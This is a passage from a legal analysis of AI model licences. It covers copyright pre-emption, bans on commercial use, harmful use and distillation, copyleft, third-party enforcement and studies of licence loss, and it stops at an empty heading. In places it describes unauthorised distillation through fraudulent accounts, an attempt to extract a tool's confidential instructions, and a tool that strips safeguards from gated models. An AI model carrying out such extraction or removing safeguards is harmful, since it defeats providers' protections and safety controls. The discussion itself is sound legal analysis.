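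The case that copyright law overrides the contract is less clear for weights than for social media posts. Alsup's concern about users' copyright has no obvious counterpart when Tarn restricts a file it made itself. Fair use is also less relevant. If copyright does not protect the weights, the start-up needs no defence to a copyright claim, so Tarn's contract does not take one away. If copyright does protect them, fair use becomes relevant again, but Tarn may not need the contract.

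Alsup's third reason, that unprotected material should stay free for everyone, applies fully to weights if they lack copyright. Tarn would answer that it was entitled to keep the weights on its own servers, and that nobody could have used them if it had. Unlike the posts on X, they became available only because Tarn offered them on terms. If courts refused to enforce those terms, some developers would stop publishing, and the public would have less to use. Easterbrook made much the same argument about discs sold cheaply to households.

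Some evidence counts against that prediction. Google and Meta both chose Apache 2.0 for new open-weight models in 2026, so developers evidently have other reasons to publish. A better example for Tarn is a company that publishes only because it can reserve commercial use, as Black Forest Labs may.

Under current case law, most US courts would probably allow an ordinary contract claim over model weights. The Second Circuit is the most likely to reject one, and in California the outcome depends largely on whether Ninth Circuit judges follow Judge Alsup or their own court's older decisions.

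### Non-commercial limits and promises to pay

Tarn's research limit closely resembles the clause in *ProCD*, which also reserved commercial use, so a court that accepts Easterbrook's reasoning would almost certainly enforce it. Even stricter courts have allowed claims based on one kind of contract, a promise to pay. In *Wrench v. Taco Bell* (2001), the Sixth Circuit let two men sue over an advertising character they had pitched to the restaurant chain, because they claimed it had agreed to pay if it used the idea. In *Forest Park Pictures v. Universal Television* (2012), the Second Circuit allowed a similar claim by a company that had pitched a television series. Copyright lets an owner forbid copying but does not itself oblige anyone to pay an agreed price, so the promise to pay was an extra element.

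Henderson and Lemley consider whether a free model with a non-commercial clause is similar, since the developer in effect tells businesses to pay or not use it. They see two difficulties. First, a developer who wants payment can ask for it directly, whereas a ban on commercial use may exclude some users however much they would pay. Second, under Alsup's approach, wanting to be paid for unprotected material counts against the licensor.

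The first difficulty depends on whether the developer sells commercial licences. Black Forest Labs sells them alongside its non-commercial licence, so a business can buy permission to use its model. Tarn does not, so the start-up could argue that Tarn is shutting businesses out rather than charging them. Tarn would improve its position by publishing a price, even a high one, and having users promise to pay it if they use the model commercially.

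Pre-emption also weakens the case for a cap on the number of machines, which the copyright cases favour. If the weights have no copyright, the cap is only a promise not to make too many copies, and section 301 reserves the right of copying to federal law. A New York court that followed *Genius* could therefore refuse to enforce the 50-machine limit against the laboratory. A fee for each extra machine would be safer as a contract term, because it is a promise to pay.

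Tarn's lawyers would face the same problem with the research limit. To win a copyright claim, they would argue that the start-up made unlicensed copies when it loaded the weights to answer customers. To keep the contract claim from being pre-empted, they would argue that the clause restricts the business of answering customers and that the copying is incidental. They could plead both in the alternative, but the start-up would use each argument against the other.

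### Bans on harmful uses

A ban on weapons targeting has little to do with copying. Copyright gives authors no right to control whether readers use a work to select weapons targets, so a licensee's promise not to do so should count as an extra element in almost any court. Henderson and Lemley expect bans on malicious code, impersonation and unlicensed professional advice to fare well for similar reasons, because they protect safety or privacy.

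Their test case is a group that uses ChatGPT to run a disinformation campaign. Its members copy posts from a social network into the chatbot, then copy the answers back as replies to real people. Two facts favour pre-emption: OpenAI owns neither the posts nor the answers, and the operation involves copying throughout. OpenAI would reply that the copying is irrelevant because it objects to the deception and the damage to its reputation.

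Decisions on the right of publicity, the right to control commercial use of one's own name or image, offer some guidance. In *Downing v. Abercrombie & Fitch* (2001), a clothing company put a photograph of surfers in its catalogue, named them and sold shirts like the ones they had worn. The Ninth Circuit let the surfers sue because the company had done much more than republish the photograph. In *Maloney v. T3Media* (2017), former college basketball players sued a company that sold copies of photographs of them. The same court held that copyright law displaced their claims because they objected only to the sale of the photographs themselves. On that distinction, Tarn should complain about what someone did with an answer, not about their reproducing it.

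Some terms on harmful-use lists fail that test. Midjourney, the image-generation company, once warned users that it would collect from them if they knowingly infringed someone else's intellectual property and this cost the company money. Henderson and Lemley think it would be odd to let a company sue its customers for breach of contract because they infringed a third party's copyright, and compare such a suit to the claims that failed in *Genius* and *X Corp*.

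Conflict pre-emption is a larger worry. A court that followed Alsup could treat even a safety clause as a private copyright law, because the clause controls who may use unprotected material and for what. Henderson and Lemley argue that courts should still enforce safety clauses, for the reason Alsup gave for leaving privacy laws alone, unless the clause disguises a commercial restriction.

Courts would have to decide how to tell when a restriction's stated purpose disguises a commercial one. Reddit's privacy argument has done well so far, but Reddit also licenses its users' posts to Google and OpenAI, which looks much like X's data business. If a developer enforced its list of prohibited uses only against rivals, or sold exemptions from it, a judge could reasonably conclude that the list served a commercial purpose. Meta's exception for American defence contractors is easier to defend because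 it followed a judgement about who should have the technology.

Whether copyright law overrides a clause may also depend on how the clause is applied. OpenRAIL-M's ban on disparaging others could support a claim against someone who ran a harassment campaign. But if a developer used the ban to stop a newspaper from publishing a critical article written with the model's help, a court would have good reason to find a conflict with copyright law, which protects criticism, and perhaps with the constitutional protection of speech.

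### The EU's treatment of unprotected databases

The EU's Court of Justice has taken almost the opposite approach to material that has no statutory protection. PR Aviation ran a Dutch website that compared the prices of low-cost flights, and it earned a commission on bookings. It collected flight data automatically from Ryanair's website, where visitors had to tick a box accepting terms that forbade automated data extraction for commercial purposes without a licence, and Ryanair sued.

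EU law gives lawful users of a protected database certain rights that no contract can remove. They may do what is necessary for normal use of the contents and extract small parts. PR Aviation relied on those rights. The Dutch courts had found that Ryanair's data qualified for neither copyright nor the EU database right, so the Dutch Supreme Court asked whether the user rights still applied.

In *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015), the Court of Justice held that the Database Directive limits contract terms only for databases that it protects, though national law might still limit the terms for others. PR Aviation objected that this left the owner of an unprotected database freer to impose terms than the owner of a protected one. The Court answered that the owner of a protected database has rights against everyone without needing a contract, whereas Ryanair had only the protection that national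 law, including contract law, gave it.

If weights do not qualify for the database right, a Dutch or French company that accepted Tarn's licence could not rely on the Database Directive to escape it. The same reasoning would probably apply to the Software Directive. If an EU court held that weights are not a computer program, a licensor could forbid by contract even the kind of study that the Software Directive protected in the SAS case, subject to national rules such as Germany's controls on unfair standard terms.

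## Bans on competing and on training with model outputs

Tarn's licence forbids users from training a competing model with Tarn-1. The main providers of hosted models have similar terms, aimed mostly at distillation. To distil a model, a developer sends it many prompts, records the answers and trains another model to imitate them. This requires no access to the original model's weights or code. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes the method as "widely used and legitimate", because AI companies routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. The legal dispute is about distilling another company's model without permission.

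### What the clauses cover

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* bar business customers from accessing its services to "build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models". OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, which cover individual users, prohibit "Using Output to develop models that compete with OpenAI". Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* contained a similar ban in April 2025. Google's general terms are broader and prohibit using AI-generated content from its services to develop any machine learning model. A shop that trained a junk-mail filter on Gemini's answers would break that rule even if it used the filter only on its own mail. OpenAI's *Business Terms* have expressly allowed such a filter, as long as the customer did not distribute it.

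Small differences in wording can decide whether a customer is in breach. Suppose a company uses a hosted model for two years to answer its own customers' questions, keeps the answers, and then decides to train a rival model on them. OpenAI's clause covers this, because the company is using output to develop a competing model. Anthropic's clause may not, because it depends on why the company *accesses* the service, and the company had an innocent reason at the time.

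Anthropic's clause also covers much more than distillation. Anthropic sells a coding assistant, so a software firm that uses Claude to build its own is arguably making a competing product. Anthropic can approve exceptions, and it has little reason to take action against a paying customer. But if it tolerated hundreds of such products and then sued one successful rival, the rival could argue that Anthropic had never understood the clause to cover them.

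### Promises about text the customer owns

Anthropic agrees that the customer "owns its Outputs", and OpenAI assigns to the user whatever rights it has in them. The companies probably had no such rights, since US copyright does not protect text without a human author. A provider therefore cannot sue someone who trains a model on its outputs for copying them, and can enforce its ban only as a contract term.

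The customer's ownership of the outputs does not cancel the ban, because people can make binding promises about things they own. Someone who buys a machine, for example, can agree not to rent it out, and the seller can sue if they do. Anthropic assigns its rights in the outputs "Subject to Customer's compliance" with the terms, but this condition penalises distillers only if Anthropic has rights in the outputs to withhold.

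The ownership clauses hurt the provider more when a court considers pre-emption. Judge Alsup ruled against X partly because it tried to control posts that belonged to its users, and OpenAI is similarly restricting the reuse of text that it has agreed belongs to the customer. Distillation also involves a lot of copying, because the developer stores the answers and trains a model on them.

Providers can reasonably reply that Bright Data collected posts anyone could read, while a distiller requests each answer under an agreement, and the answer would not exist without the request. A court that follows *ProCD* would treat the customer's promise as enough. Judge Thompson's order in the Reddit case also suggests that a clause restricting access, like Anthropic's, is safer than one restricting later use of the text.

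### Copyright misuse

A copyright owner who uses a licence to suppress competition can lose the power to enforce the copyright. In the leading case, Lasercomb made software for designing the steel dies that cut cardboard into boxes. Its standard licence forbade customers to develop any die-making software of their own for 99 years. Holiday Steel, a rival die maker, bypassed the copy protection and sold an almost identical program under another name.

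In *Lasercomb v. Reynolds* (1990), the Fourth Circuit refused to enforce Lasercomb's copyright, even though Holiday Steel had plainly copied the program and had never signed the 99-year clause. The court held that a defendant only has to prove that the owner is using the copyright in a way that conflicts with the public policy behind it, not that the owner breached antitrust law. Lasercomb could sue for infringement again once it had ended the misuse, and its fraud claim survived.

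The Fifth Circuit applied the doctrine to a narrower restriction in *Alcatel v. DGI* (1999). DSC, a maker of telephone switches that Alcatel later bought, licensed its operating software for use only with its own equipment. DGI made expansion cards for the switches and had to load the software to test them. The court held that DSC was using its software copyright to control the market for cards it had not patented, and refused it an injunction based on that copyright.

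Misuse is a defence to copyright infringement and generally does not defeat a contract claim, so it does little for a customer who distils a hosted model. It is a greater danger to open-weight developers who claim copyright. If Tarn sued the laboratory over its extra 30 machines, the laboratory could argue that the ban on training competing models was misuse, even though it never trained one. Tarn would answer that its users may build any model they like without Tarn-1, whereas Lasercomb's customers could not write die-making software at all. That distinguishes *Lasercomb* but not *Alcatel*, because DSC had also restricted only the use of its own software. A developer who wants to use copyright to enforce a machine limit may be better off without the ban on competing.

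### Antitrust limits

US antitrust law usually lets a company choose its customers. A company with market power runs a greater antitrust risk when it supplies customers on condition that they not deal with its competitors. Facebook once let outside developers connect their apps to its network but forbade them to use the connection to duplicate its core features. Dozens of states challenged that policy. In *New York v. Meta Platforms* (2023), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. rejected their claim because the policy limited what developers could do with Facebook's own platform and did not stop them from dealing with its rivals.

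Most anti-distillation clauses are limited in the same way. Anthropic's customers may build a competing model without Claude, and they may buy from OpenAI too. Because several companies sell strong models, it would also be hard to show that any one of them has enough market power. The providers' similar terms do not by themselves prove an agreement between them, even if every leading provider has such a ban and a newcomer therefore has nowhere to lawfully buy model outputs for training.

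Direct cooperation is riskier. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun working together against Chinese distillers. Sharing evidence of fraudulent accounts is easy to defend, but a joint decision about which competitors to cut off would be much harder to justify.

### The freedom to reverse-engineer

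Companies may generally take a rival's product apart to learn how it works, and US trade secret law treats this as a lawful way to discover a secret. In *Bonito Boats v. Thunder Craft* (1989), the US Supreme Court struck down a Florida statute that banned copying a boat hull by taking a mould from it, because federal patent law leaves unpatented designs free to copy. Distillation is a lot like taking a mould, because the copier reproduces the product without having to understand the design.

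The Florida statute, however, bound everyone, whereas a provider relies on its customer's promise. The Federal Circuit held in *Bowers* that a customer can promise not to reverse-engineer. EU law is more protective of people who study software, but it doesn't help distillers much. Article 5(3) of the Software Directive covers someone entitled to use a *copy* of a program, and the customer of a hosted model never receives one. The article also protects study that aims to find the ideas behind a program, while a distiller mostly wants the model's performance. OpenAI's European terms allow for local law that protects reverse engineering, but its ban on developing competing models has no such exception.

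Collecting information can also be unlawful because of how it is done. Compulife sold access to a database of life insurance prices, and its website gave free quotes to the public. A hacker working for its competitors used a bot to take more than 43 million quotes in four days. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), the Eleventh Circuit held that this could be theft of trade secrets even though anyone could look up a single quote. A provider could similarly argue that millions of answers reveal something about its model that no ordinary user could learn.

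### The allegations of 2026

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of having more than 16 million exchanges (a prompt and its answer) with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It alleged that they had breached its regional restrictions as well as its other terms, because it does not offer Claude commercially in China. In June it complained about Alibaba in a letter to US senators and White House officials. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, gave the letter's figures as nearly 29 million exchanges and nearly 25,000 accounts between April and June.

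Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) extended the accusations to seven laboratories:

| Laboratory | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu | Not accused | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
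| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure |
| SenseTime | Not accused | No figure |

Alibaba's September figure partly covers the same weeks as the June letter, so the two cannot be added together. Anthropic traced the accounts through network addresses and request data, among other evidence, and no court has tested its conclusions. The totals also include requests that were not for collecting training answers. Most of Zhipu's traffic, for example, was for cleaning data it had already collected. Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot had passed almost 300,000 requests from its own customers to Claude in ten days and shown the customers Claude's replies as if they came from Kimi. If so, Moonshot was reselling the service, which the same clause in Anthropic's terms forbids.

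China's Foreign Ministry called similar accusations from the White House "groundless". Chen and Zhang, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quoted Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, who argued that distillation is common across the industry and that Chinese companies use lawful data. Three months later, Anthropic accused SenseTime itself. Alibaba had not answered the newspaper's questions when the article appeared.

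Some critics have responded to the accusation by pointing to Anthropic's own conduct. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic, wrote that Anthropic was "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". Fortune (2026) pointed to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors who alleged that it had downloaded their books from pirate libraries. This is a fair political point but a weak legal defence. Under the doctrine of unclean hands, US courts can refuse an injunction to a claimant that has itself behaved badly, but only if the misconduct relates directly to the dispute. Anthropic's handling of the authors' books has little connection with the promises Alibaba made when it opened an account.

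### Free-riding and safety

Providers argue that distillers free-ride on their work. Anthropic alleges that competitors can acquire powerful capabilities in a fraction of the time and cost of independent development. If so, companies will have less reason to spend heavily on new models. That is a sensible reason for the clause, and a court following *ProCD* would not need a better one. But US law allows much free-riding. *Feist* let a telephone publisher's rivals copy its listings however much effort it had spent on them, and a judge who shared Alsup's view would see the wish to recover an investment as a copyright claim under another name.

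Anthropic also makes a safety argument, that distilled models are unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop Claude from helping with weapons or cyberattacks. In its September report, it added that its own research had found distilled models could gain dangerous capabilities even when the copied answers contained little about those subjects. Courts may be more willing to enforce a clause that protects safety, but this clause is poorly suited to that purpose. A competitor that distilled Claude would break it even if it added excellent safeguards, while a criminal group that distilled Claude for its own use, with no safeguards, might not be building a competing product. A provider that wants to rely on the safety argument should ban unauthorised distillation whether or not the result competes.

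### Lawsuits and government proposals

No provider appears to have sued over distillation so far. Tian accused Anthropic of using litigation to protect a monopoly, but the article did not identify a case. The closest suit is probably one that OpenEvidence, an American company with an AI tool for doctors, filed in 2025. OpenEvidence alleged that a competitor, Pathway Medical, had used someone else's medical credentials to gain access and tried to trick the tool into revealing its confidential instructions. The case concerned those instructions, not training on the tool's answers.

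Instead of suing, Anthropic has closed accounts, demanded proof of identity and changed what users can see of Claude's reasoning. A lawsuit would take years and would invite a ruling on whether the clause is valid. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut the data that distillers collect by around 90 to 99 percent.

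Governments have so far supported the providers without creating a new legal right against distillation. A White House memorandum of 23 April described "industrial-scale campaigns" by entities based mainly in China. In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. It named Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Zhipu (as Z.AI) and StepFun, and described their conduct as a breach of the US companies' terms of use. The agencies recommended that US companies detect suspicious use, share information and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. Altering answers could itself breach a provider's contract with a customer. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement for business customers promised that its services would work substantially as documented, so a paying customer whom OpenAI wrongly suspected and served worse answers could sue.

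### Registered customers and outputs found online

A provider's strongest claim is against a company that opened an account, clicked to accept the terms and then distilled the model. Using a false name does not release the company from the agreement. If the company used stolen credentials, or kept opening new accounts after being banned, the provider may also have claims for fraud or under the federal anti-hacking statute. Breaking the ban on competing is unlikely to violate that statute on its own, because the Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that someone entitled to obtain information does not violate it by using the information for a forbidden purpose.

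Fraud also affects how much the provider can recover. Anthropic's terms exclude lost profits and cap each side's liability at the fees from the previous 12 months, so a distiller with an honest account might owe little more than it had already paid. In 2025 the California Supreme Court held that a contract can limit damages for a pure breach of contract but not for wilful injury. The cap might therefore protect an honest distiller but not one that used fake accounts. OpenAI's 2025 agreement lifts its cap for wilful misconduct, which would probably include deliberate distillation.

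Someone who trains on outputs found online has made no promise to the provider. The outputs probably have no copyright, and if they do, it belongs to the users who generated them, not the provider. People have posted huge numbers of chatbot answers on public websites, so a developer that collects web pages for training will copy some of them, even unintentionally. Buying transcripts is similar but less innocent. Anthropic alleged that SenseTime had bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, much as Tarn's rival bought a collection of Tarn-1's outputs.

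OpenAI's European terms define "Output" as what the user receives in response to their own input, so even a registered user who trains a competing model on answers that strangers have posted does not appear to break the ban. Google's general terms have no such limit, so a Google user who did the same with Gemini's answers would probably break the ban.

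## Users who never dealt with the licensor

Tarn has no contract claim against the drone manufacturer because of privity, the rule that a contract binds only the people who made it. Two people can agree that a third may enforce their contract, but they cannot impose duties on that person without that person's consent. To enforce its restrictions against people who got its model from someone else, a developer therefore needs either a right that holds against everyone, such as copyright, or a new agreement with each of them.

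### How copyleft terms follow the copy

Free-software developers dealt with this problem through copyright. A copyleft licence, of which the GNU General Public License (GPL) is the best known, lets anyone copy, change and distribute a program, provided that they pass it on under the same terms and supply the source code. Suppose a programmer releases a calendar program under the GPL, a phone maker copies it, and a retailer copies it from the phone maker. The retailer has promised the programmer nothing, but its permission comes directly from the programmer, not from the phone maker. In *Neo4j, Inc. v. PureThink, LLC* (2023), the US District Court for the Northern District of California described this mechanism in the AGPL, a version of the GPL for software that people use over a network. Each new holder takes a licence from the "original licensors", and nobody who passes the program on may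 add restrictions.

If the retailer relies on the licence, it has to follow the terms. If it rejects the licence, it has no permission to copy or distribute the program, and the programmer can sue for copyright infringement without proving a contract. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, the model-railway case, a US court enforced the terms of a free licence in this way.

The copyleft method suits use restrictions less well, because its duties apply when somebody copies, changes or distributes a program, and the GPL does not limit running one. Someone who breaks a ban on weapons targeting may be breaking a promise without infringing copyright, as the players who broke Blizzard's ban on bots were.

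The method also fails if the retailer needs no permission. If weights carry no copyright, anyone who receives the file can copy, alter and sell it without accepting the licence that comes with it. The licence is then only an offer of a contract, which the new holder can decline. Black Forest Labs' clause grants each recipient rights directly from the company, as copyleft licences do, and has the same weakness.

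### Removing a clause from the Neo4j licence

Litigation over the database program Neo4j raises the question of which terms a later holder must accept. The program's maker had offered its enterprise edition free under the AGPL. In May 2018 it kept the AGPL's text but attached the Commons Clause, which barred non-paying users from reselling the program and from selling certain support services. Six months later it released the next version only under a commercial licence.

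PureThink, a consultancy and former Neo4j partner, removed the clause, according to the Free Software Foundation (2025), which publishes the AGPL. PureThink relied on section 7 of the AGPL, which lets a recipient remove a "further restriction" from a program. The company and its manager, John Mark Suhy, then promoted a version called ONgDB as free and open source.

The trial court held that section 7 did not allow this. In a passage that the Open Source Initiative's *User beware* quotes, the judge reasoned that the AGPL's ban on further restrictions applies only to licensees, and that a licensor may license its own software on any terms it chooses. The Ninth Circuit agreed in an unpublished ruling, which is not binding precedent, and held that the description of ONgDB was literally false.

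Suhy later appealed to the Ninth Circuit again. *SFC Files Amicus Brief in Support of Users' Rights under AGPLv3§7* (2025), published by the Software Freedom Conservancy, an American charity that promotes free software, argues that users should be able to remove such restrictions even when the original licensor added them. The Conservancy also argued in its brief that Neo4j chose to adopt the whole AGPL and that the court should not save it from a poor choice. The appeal was pending in March 2025, and no report of a decision seems to have appeared since.

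A win for Suhy would help few users of AI models. Moonshot also added a term to a standard licence for K2, but it used the MIT licence, which gives nobody a right to remove additions. The ruling would matter more to a developer who attached a non-commercial clause to a GPL-family licence. In either case, the later holder is looking for permission in the licence, which nobody needs in order to copy an unprotected file.

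### Flow-down clauses and the Vizio case

Many AI licences have what lawyers call a flow-down clause, which requires users to pass on the terms with the model. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *From Hugging Face to GitHub* that licences written for machine learning commonly require an application to include the model's original terms, even if the application's own code has a different licence. If the laboratory gives Tarn-1 to a museum without the terms, Tarn can sue the laboratory for breaking its promise, but the museum has not agreed to the terms.

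If the laboratory includes the terms and the museum accepts them, this second contract may be between the museum and the laboratory, without Tarn as a party. The laboratory has little reason to sue the museum, so Tarn would have to argue that it is a third-party beneficiary, meaning a non-party entitled to enforce the contract. California courts ask whether the third party would benefit, whether providing that benefit was a motivating purpose of the contract, and whether letting the third party sue fits the contract's aims. A use restriction that the laboratory includes only because Tarn requires it is a good candidate, and a sentence naming Tarn as a beneficiary would remove most of the doubt. In England, the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 gives effect to such a sentence.

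A Californian lawsuit may clarify when an outsider can enforce a software licence. Software Freedom Conservancy bought a Vizio smart TV in 2018 and found that it contained software under the GPL, which requires companies that distribute such software to make the source code available. The Conservancy sued in 2021 as a customer, not as an author of the software. Kühn (2026), in *Some Unfortunate Delays in our Struggle for Copyleft Justice*, written for the Conservancy, alleges that Vizio's TVs contain more than a dozen packages under the GPL and a related licence, and that the company has never supplied the complete code.

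Vizio first argued that the dispute belonged in federal court because the GPL was purely a copyright licence. A federal judge disagreed in May 2022 and sent the case back to state court, according to LWN's *SFC v. Vizio remanded back to California state courts* (2022). DLA Piper's *SFC v. Vizio survives motion for summary judgment on third-party beneficiary issue* (2024) reports that the state court then held that copyright law did not pre-empt the contract claim, and refused to decide the case for Vizio without a trial.

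The Conservancy argues that everyone who buys a product containing GPL software is an intended beneficiary of the licence. It also argues that Vizio made a direct promise, because a menu on the TV offered the source code and a Conservancy employee accepted through customer support. In December 2025 Judge Sandy Leal provisionally ruled that Vizio had to provide the code (Software Freedom Conservancy, *Judge Issues Tentative Ruling in Favor of SFC*, 2025). But in February 2026 she left both arguments for trial, according to Baker Botts' *When Consumers Enforce Open Source* (2026). She found that the beneficiary question was unsettled, partly because the two sides disputed the licence's purpose, and that they also disagreed about who had asked for the code and when. PPC Land (2026) gave 10 August 2026 as the start of the jury trial, but no verdict seems to have been reported.

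In the Vizio case, unlike Tarn's, the party at the end of the chain is suing the company in the middle. A win for the Conservancy would therefore help the people AI licences are supposed to protect more than it would help developers. Someone whom a user harassed with a model's help might argue that the licence's ban on harassment was for their benefit. Their claim would still depend on the harasser having accepted the licence, and Tarn would still have no claim against anyone who had not.

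### Attaching the restriction to the thing itself

In land law, a buyer's promise to the seller not to build on a garden can also bind the next buyer. Such a restriction is one kind of servitude. Manufacturers have tried to do the same by printing restrictions on goods, but courts have mostly refused to enforce these against later buyers. In *Bobbs-Merrill v. Straus* (1908), a publisher had printed a notice in a novel that anyone selling it for less than a dollar would infringe its copyright. The US Supreme Court held that copyright did not let the publisher control the price charged by a shop that had made no agreement about it.

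Phonograph records are the closest parallel to model weights, because US federal copyright did not cover sound recordings until 1972. In the 1930s record companies printed notices on their labels that the records were not licensed for radio broadcast. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court enforced such a notice against a radio station in *Waring v. WDAS* (1937). Three years later, in *RCA v. Whiteman*, the Second Circuit allowed a New York station to play records with a similar notice. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that any rights in the performance ended when the company sold the record, and that the company could not bind later owners by attaching a servitude to the record.

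English law has a similar split. In 1926 the Privy Council, then the final court for much of the British Empire, held that someone who bought a steamship knowing it was under charter had to respect the charter. In 1958 an English judge declined to follow that ruling.

Molly Shaffer Van Houweling's *The New Servitudes* (2008) tested software licences against the traditional objections to servitudes on land, which are that a later holder may not know about the restriction, that it may outlast its purpose, and that it may harm people outside the bargain. Christina Mulligan's *Personal Property Servitudes on the Internet of Things* (2016) examined the problem of household devices that contain licensed software. The traditional objections apply strongly to model weights. A buyer of land can search a public register, but somebody who finds a renamed model file has nowhere to look up its restrictions.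 If Tarn closed down, there might be nobody left to ask for an exemption.

Henderson and Lemley note that where courts have enforced "covenants running with the software", the terms generally accompanied a specific item and appeared to each new user. ProCD's program displayed its licence whenever it ran, but a weights file cannot display anything by itself. A developer could come closer to this by shipping the model inside its own application, with a screen that requires agreement, but the screen would not appear to anyone using weights extracted from the application. Henderson and Lemley also doubt that a developer has any property in weights or outputs to which a covenant could attach.

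### Helping a licensee break its contract

A person who is not party to a contract can still be liable for causing someone else to breach it. The rule goes back to *Lumley v Gye* (1853), in which a London theatre manager persuaded the opera singer Johanna Wagner to abandon her exclusive engagement at a rival theatre. US states have similar rules, under which the claimant generally has to prove a valid contract, the defendant's knowledge of it, intentional acts that caused a breach, and loss. Some states also require proof that the defendant acted improperly.

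Blizzard brought an interference claim against MDY, the maker of the *World of Warcraft* bot Glider, alongside its copyright claims. The Ninth Circuit, applying Arizona law, found that players had a contract with Blizzard, that MDY knew about it, and that MDY had reprogrammed the bot to escape detection after Blizzard banned most Glider users. The court left for trial only whether MDY's conduct was improper. It also held that copyright law did not pre-empt the claim. The Second Circuit, however, had held in *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1983) that copyright law pre-empted a publisher's interference claim over leaked extracts from President Ford's memoirs.

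A company that sold a tool for stripping the licence and safeguards from gated models, and advertised it to people who had just clicked "I agree", would be in much the same position as MDY. The drone manufacturer's position is different because, if somebody had posted Tarn-1 before the manufacturer found it, the manufacturer did not cause that breach, even if it later learned about the terms. Tarn would need evidence that the manufacturer had asked a licensee for the file. Deliberately avoiding reading the licence would not necessarily protect the manufacturer, since English courts treat turning a blind eye as knowledge.

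The claim also requires an actual breach. Henderson and Lemley point out that AI companies generally do not stop users from sharing outputs, so a person who runs queries for someone else may not have breached the licence. Tarn has this problem in its claim against the rival, because Tarn's licence does not forbid users to sell a collection of answers.

### One model in four hands

Suppose Tarn's licence requires anyone who passes the model on to include the terms. A researcher accepts the whole licence by clicking "I agree" and downloads Tarn-1. Tarn now has a contract claim if she breaks any enforceable part of the licence. She then sends the file to a friend without the terms, which breaks her promise. If copyright protects the weights, she has probably infringed it too, because Tarn had not permitted her to distribute copies that way.

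The friend runs a website of free models and posts the file there under an MIT licence. He has promised Tarn nothing. If he asked the researcher for the file to avoid Tarn's page, Tarn may have an interference claim, but if she simply sent it to him, Tarn has no contract or interference claim. If copyright protects the file, he would be infringing by distributing copies without permission. His good faith would be no defence, although it might reduce what he owes. The MIT licence gives users no rights, because he had no rights to grant.

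A small company downloads the file from the friend's site, fine-tunes it to recognise vehicles in aerial photographs, and publishes the new version. Its staff may recognise Tarn-1 and even read Tarn's terms, but knowing about an offer is not the same as accepting it. In *Register.com v. Verio*, Verio's knowledge of the terms mattered because Verio kept taking data from Register.com's own computers, whereas the small company takes nothing from Tarn. If Tarn held copyright in the weights, the company would have needed its permission to copy and adapt them, and the company's changes would not remove that need.

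The drone manufacturer builds the fine-tuned model into its product. If the weights are not protected by copyright, Tarn has no claim against it. If they are, the manufacturer faces the same choice as the retailer in the GPL example. If it denies having a licence, each copy it loads onto a drone is an infringement. If it relies on Tarn's public licence, it has to accept the weapons ban in it. A company that never dealt with Tarn could therefore be worse off under copyright law than a licensee who accepted the terms and then broke them, since the licensee may have broken only a contractual promise.

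### How often the terms disappear

Researchers at Queen's University in Canada have published three studies of what happens to licences as models move from Hugging Face into code on GitHub. In 2025, Jewitt and colleagues selected models with more than 20 "likes" from records of about 1.6 million. They searched GitHub for Python files that named one of these models, and analysed the code to check that it loaded the model. This left 6,999 models and 136,375 repositories. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) traced 124,278 chains from a training dataset through a model to an application. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced 232,270 chains in July 2026 and grouped licences by the obligations they impose.

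| Study | Sample for the step from model to application | What the researchers looked for | Share that kept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jewitt and colleagues, September 2025 | 362,424 links | A machine-learning licence, such as a RAIL or Llama licence | 0.4% |
| Jewitt and colleagues, February 2026 | 2,104 links from models with complete permissive licence files | The model's copyright notice | 5.75% |
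| Jewitt and colleagues, July 2026 | 87,639 chains with a known licence at every stage | A machine-learning licence | 4.2% |

The first study also reported that 35.5% of the links from models to applications conflicted with the model's licence. In most of these conflicts, the model had a machine-learning licence and the application had a permissive one. The figure depends heavily on the study's own rules about which licences are compatible. The rate was 3.2% under the EU's compatibility table, which has no rules for AI licences.

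None of these percentages is a rate of proven breaches. A programmer can put an MIT licence on their own code without claiming to license the model that the code uses. Code that loads a model by its Hugging Face name also normally fetches the weights from the developer's own page, so the application may never have distributed them. In the July study, 314 of 321 applications that used StarCoder, a code-writing model, did not carry its licence forward. But StarCoder's page requires users to accept the terms before downloading the model, so someone who installs one of those applications may still have to agree. Omitting the licence is more serious when the application includes the weights or runs the model on its own server, because its users then have no reason to visit the page.

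The February audit covered only three permissive licences, MIT, Apache 2.0 and BSD-3, so its findings concern notices rather than use restrictions. Of the 4,077 models with one of these labels, 95.8% lacked the full licence text, so the next user had no full text to pass on. Of 462 models and datasets from 15 leading organisations, only seven had both the text and a copyright notice. If leading organisations leave out a standard text that is easy to include, a flow-down clause that relies on every user to copy a long list of prohibitions is unlikely to do better.

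Restrictions can also be lost earlier, when a model is trained on a restricted dataset. The July study found 89 models trained on Wukong100m, a dataset whose licence prohibits commercial use and derivatives, and none of them carried that restriction forward. The chains studied may not be typical of all models, since only about 7% of the models on Hugging Face declare their training data. The researchers advise rights holders to use contracts or gated access as well as labels.

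### Cursor and Rakuten

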